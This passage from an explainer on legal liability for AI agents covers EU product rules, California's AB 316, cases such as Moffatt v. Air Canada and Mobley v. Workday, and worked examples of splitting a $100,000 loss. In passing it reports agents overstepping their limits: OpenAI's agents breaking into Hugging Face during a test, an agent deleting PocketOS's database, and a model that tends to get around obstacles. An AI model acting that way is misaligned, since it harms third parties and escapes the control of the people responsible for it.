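| Deletes a family's only copy of its photos | Yes, if a defect caused it |
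| Deletes photos that the family can restore free from a backup | Probably not, as there may be no material loss |
| Injures a person by changing the settings on a medical device | Yes, if a defect caused it |
| Buys an unwanted plane ticket | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Deletes a company's database, as at PocketOS | No, because the data is for professional use |
| Publishes a patient's records | Not for the breach of privacy itself, though data protection law may |

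Most of the accidents described so far would therefore fall outside it. It also affects platforms only lightly. An online marketplace that sells other companies' products is liable like a distributor only if an average consumer would think the marketplace, or a trader under its control, supplied the product, and the marketplace fails to promptly identify a responsible company in the EU.

The EU had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault-based claims easier, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for legislation. The debate includes harm during testing. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. The new product rules would be little help in such a case, both because nobody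 had yet put that set-up on the market and because the victim was a company.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a claim by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously (California Civil Code, section 1714.46). This covers model providers, developers and users. It probably doesn't cover a shop or cloud host that merely received an agent's command, but such a company would have little use for that defense.

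The section creates no new right to compensation. The victim still has to prove negligence or another claim, and the defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A developer can no longer argue that the agent acted by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, and that argument may depend on much the same evidence.

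The change still has some value because a defendant now has to connect its argument to a human decision that the court can judge, such as what it tested or which tools it provided. AB 316 doesn't settle how to divide the loss when several companies are at fault and each blames the others.

### Four cases so far

Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger, Jake Moffatt, a discount that the airline later refused. As Schneier recounts, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", a defense that California has now banned. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. The decision was final, but the case was small and the ruling doesn't bind other courts. The tribunal also did not need to decide whether the chatbot's supplier should share the cost.

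In June 2026 a German court ruled that Google is liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users can check the answers, and described the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier cautioned that the ruling might not hold. Like *Moffatt*, the case concerns what an AI system told people, not an action it took for them.

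*Mobley v. Workday* comes closer to dividing liability among the companies that supply and use an AI system. Derek Mobley claims that Workday's software, which employers use to screen job applicants, discriminated against him by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let much of the claim proceed, on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because the employers had delegated part of their hiring to it. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed the age claim to go ahead as a collective action. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated. If the theory succeeds, a supplier could be directly liable to people who never dealt with it.

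California's suit against OpenAI could test liability for agents' actions more directly. The state sued on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The case is at the complaint stage. OpenAI was the model provider, developer and user of the agents, so deciding whom to sue is easier than in most accidents. A state victory would therefore give little guidance on how to split the cost between separate companies.

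### Dividing a $100,000 loss

Suppose an agent corrupts a small business's records, causing a $100,000 loss. A court assigns 50% of the fault to the agent's developer, 30% to a start-up that supplied a faulty tool, and 20% to a cloud host. The start-up is insolvent and can pay nothing.

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the business recovers $50,000 from the developer and $20,000 from the host. It bears the remaining $30,000, though it did nothing wrong.

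Under joint and several liability, the business can collect the whole $100,000 from either solvent company, which can then claim a contribution from the other. If those two share the start-up's $30,000 in proportion to their fault, five to two, the developer pays $71,429 in the end and the host $28,571. The EU directive imposes joint and several liability when several companies are liable for the same damage. California generally applies it to economic losses, but makes each defendant pay only its own share of damages for pain and suffering.

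Contracts can change these results. Software suppliers commonly cap what they owe a customer at the fees the customer has paid over the past year. The table compares five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Victim recovers | Developer pays | Cloud host pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each owes only its own share | $70,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $100,000 | $71,429 | $28,571 |
| Own share only, and the victim's contract caps the developer's liability at $10,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
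| Joint and several, but the host's contract with the developer caps its contribution at $5,000 | $100,000 | $95,000 | $5,000 |
| Joint and several, but the developer has only $15,000 and its insurer won't pay | $100,000 | $15,000 | $85,000 |

In the third row, the victim is the developer's customer and has accepted the cap, which costs the victim $40,000. In the fourth row, the victim is an outsider, so the cap between the two companies doesn't apply to them. They collect everything from the developer, which can then recover only $5,000 from the host.

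An indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses, can move the cost to a party that was not at fault. If the developer's terms require its customer to cover outsiders' claims about the agent, the developer can bill the customer $95,000. It will collect that amount only if the customer has the money.

Insurance normally protects both the defendant and the victim, because it provides money that a small company doesn't have. An exclusion for harm caused by AI removes that protection. In the last row, the developer's policy contains such an exclusion, so the host pays 85% of the loss although it was only 20% at fault. If each company owed only its own share, the victim would recover $35,000. Joint and several liability protects victims, but it does so by making the richest defendant cover what the others can't pay.

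The stronger party usually writes the contract. IMDA's group worried that every company along the chain would disclaim responsibility until the risk reached the end user. A large business can negotiate better terms, such as a right to cancel an agent's purchases within a week, but a consumer can usually only accept the terms or go without. Singapore restricts certain disclaimers, and the EU directive bars companies from using contracts to limit what they owe an injured person under it. Companies can still divide the cost among themselves. For example, a small software company can get a manufacturer to agree not to seek compensation from it for a faulty component, which should keep some small suppliers in business but also gives them less reason to be careful.

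### Does the law need changing?

Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that tort law, the law on civil wrongs such as negligence, needs only targeted changes. In this view, AI largely resembles other products and poses special problems mainly when systems are very complex or bring large benefits to people who don't pay for them. Courts already deal with uncertain causes in medical malpractice cases, where nobody can be sure whether a patient would have recovered with better treatment.

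Herbosch's most practical suggestion is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. US law traditionally distinguishes a manufacturing defect, where one item departs from its intended design, from a design defect, where the whole design is unsafe. A maker is strictly liable for a manufacturing defect, while a claimant who alleges a design defect often has to show that a reasonable alternative existed. Herbosch's approach would therefore spare the victim from proposing a better way to design the model. The victim would still have to show that the data was inadequate and caused the harm, which members of IMDA's group considered nearly impossible because nobody can say exactly how much data, or how much variety, a model needs.

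The UK taskforce and most of IMDA's group also thought existing law could handle many cases with some adaptation. But they were discussing legal principles, which are little help to someone who can't afford the experts needed to prove a claim.

Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability for agents, especially for the companies that develop the models. The concern about these companies is reasonable because they choose the training data and run the main safety tests, but often have no contract with the victim, and a court may find the connection too remote for a duty of care. Agency law may not cover them either. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), law professor Christina Lee calls agent developers "shadow principals" because they keep a hidden influence over agents that are supposed to serve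 users. Agency law has no category for this influence, and Lee proposes adapting duties such as loyalty to cover it.

The strongest counterargument is that a model provider can't anticipate every use of a general-purpose model. Some members of IMDA's group would therefore expect it to guard only against general risks, such as leaking data or following an attacker's instructions, and leave specific risks to the businesses that know how the model will be used. That seems right when the harm comes from permissions a developer chose badly, but it doesn't excuse a provider that knows its model tends to get around obstacles and fails to tell the developer. Weil also calls for changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks (*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, 2026).

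In a blog post, Srinivasan argues that both the law and the debate about it assume too simple a picture. A single request may now pass through agents from several companies. Suppose company X's agent hands a task to company Y's agent, which calls company Z's, and harm results from the combination. No person chose that combination, and the user's company may not know which agents took part. This causes trouble for three legal approaches:

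- Product law assumes that somebody selected the components in advance. It is unclear whether X assembled a product when its agent picked the others during the task.
- The rule that makes a principal answer for an agent requires someone who authorised the act. AB 316 prevents X, Y and Z from blaming the AI's autonomy, but doesn't determine which of them should pay.
- Rules for dividing fault need evidence of what each agent contributed, and most such systems don't record it.

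Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record of every handoff, showing which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity linked to its developer. Legislators would then set rules for dividing the loss, perhaps by presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless the developer proves otherwise.

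Srinivasan's position offers the most useful immediate step of the three, because a court needs a record whichever liability rule it applies. It would also fit well with the EU's new rules. If a law required agents to keep these logs, a court would presume an agent without them was defective, so a developer could not gain by not keeping them.

Records can't always settle who should pay for a loss. After the PocketOS deletion, both sides agreed on the command, the token and the result but still disagreed about who was to blame. In Alice's case, the agent's reasoning was on record, but every party may have been careful. If so, a legislature would still have to decide who bears a loss that is nobody's fault.

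### Whether the party that could have prevented the harm pays

Liability falls on that party only some of the time, and it depends heavily on who the victim is.

Someone in the EU who is injured by a defective new agent will have the best chance of compensation. They can claim the full amount from the developer or the maker of a defective component, the companies that had the most control over the defect. But the maker of an agent without a defect won't pay for harm that a platform could have prevented more easily.

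When an AI action harms a business customer, who pays usually depends more on the contract than on who could have prevented the harm. Railway could prevent deletions like the one at PocketOS for all its customers by changing one interface. But if a host's terms cap its liability at a year's fees, a customer that pays $2,000 a year can claim at most $2,000 for a $100,000 loss, unless a court refuses to enforce the cap. The law then gives the host little reason to spend more on the safeguard, though concern for its reputation may. The car-rental firms that relied on PocketOS were one step further from Railway, so their most obvious claim was against PocketOS, which had lost its own data and could least afford to pay.

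Outsiders aren't bound by those caps, but they have to prove that a company they never dealt with owed them a duty and was careless. Hugging Face knows which company ran the agents that attacked it. If the attacker had been using a downloaded open-weight model, Hugging Face might have had a strong legal claim but no identifiable defendant who could pay damages.

Small losses, such as the dental practice's $70 overpayment for gloves, may never reach a court, even if the developer could have prevented them for a few cents per customer. The same overpayment would cost a million customers $70 million in total. A regulator or a collective lawsuit could make the developer pay, but someone first has to notice the pattern.
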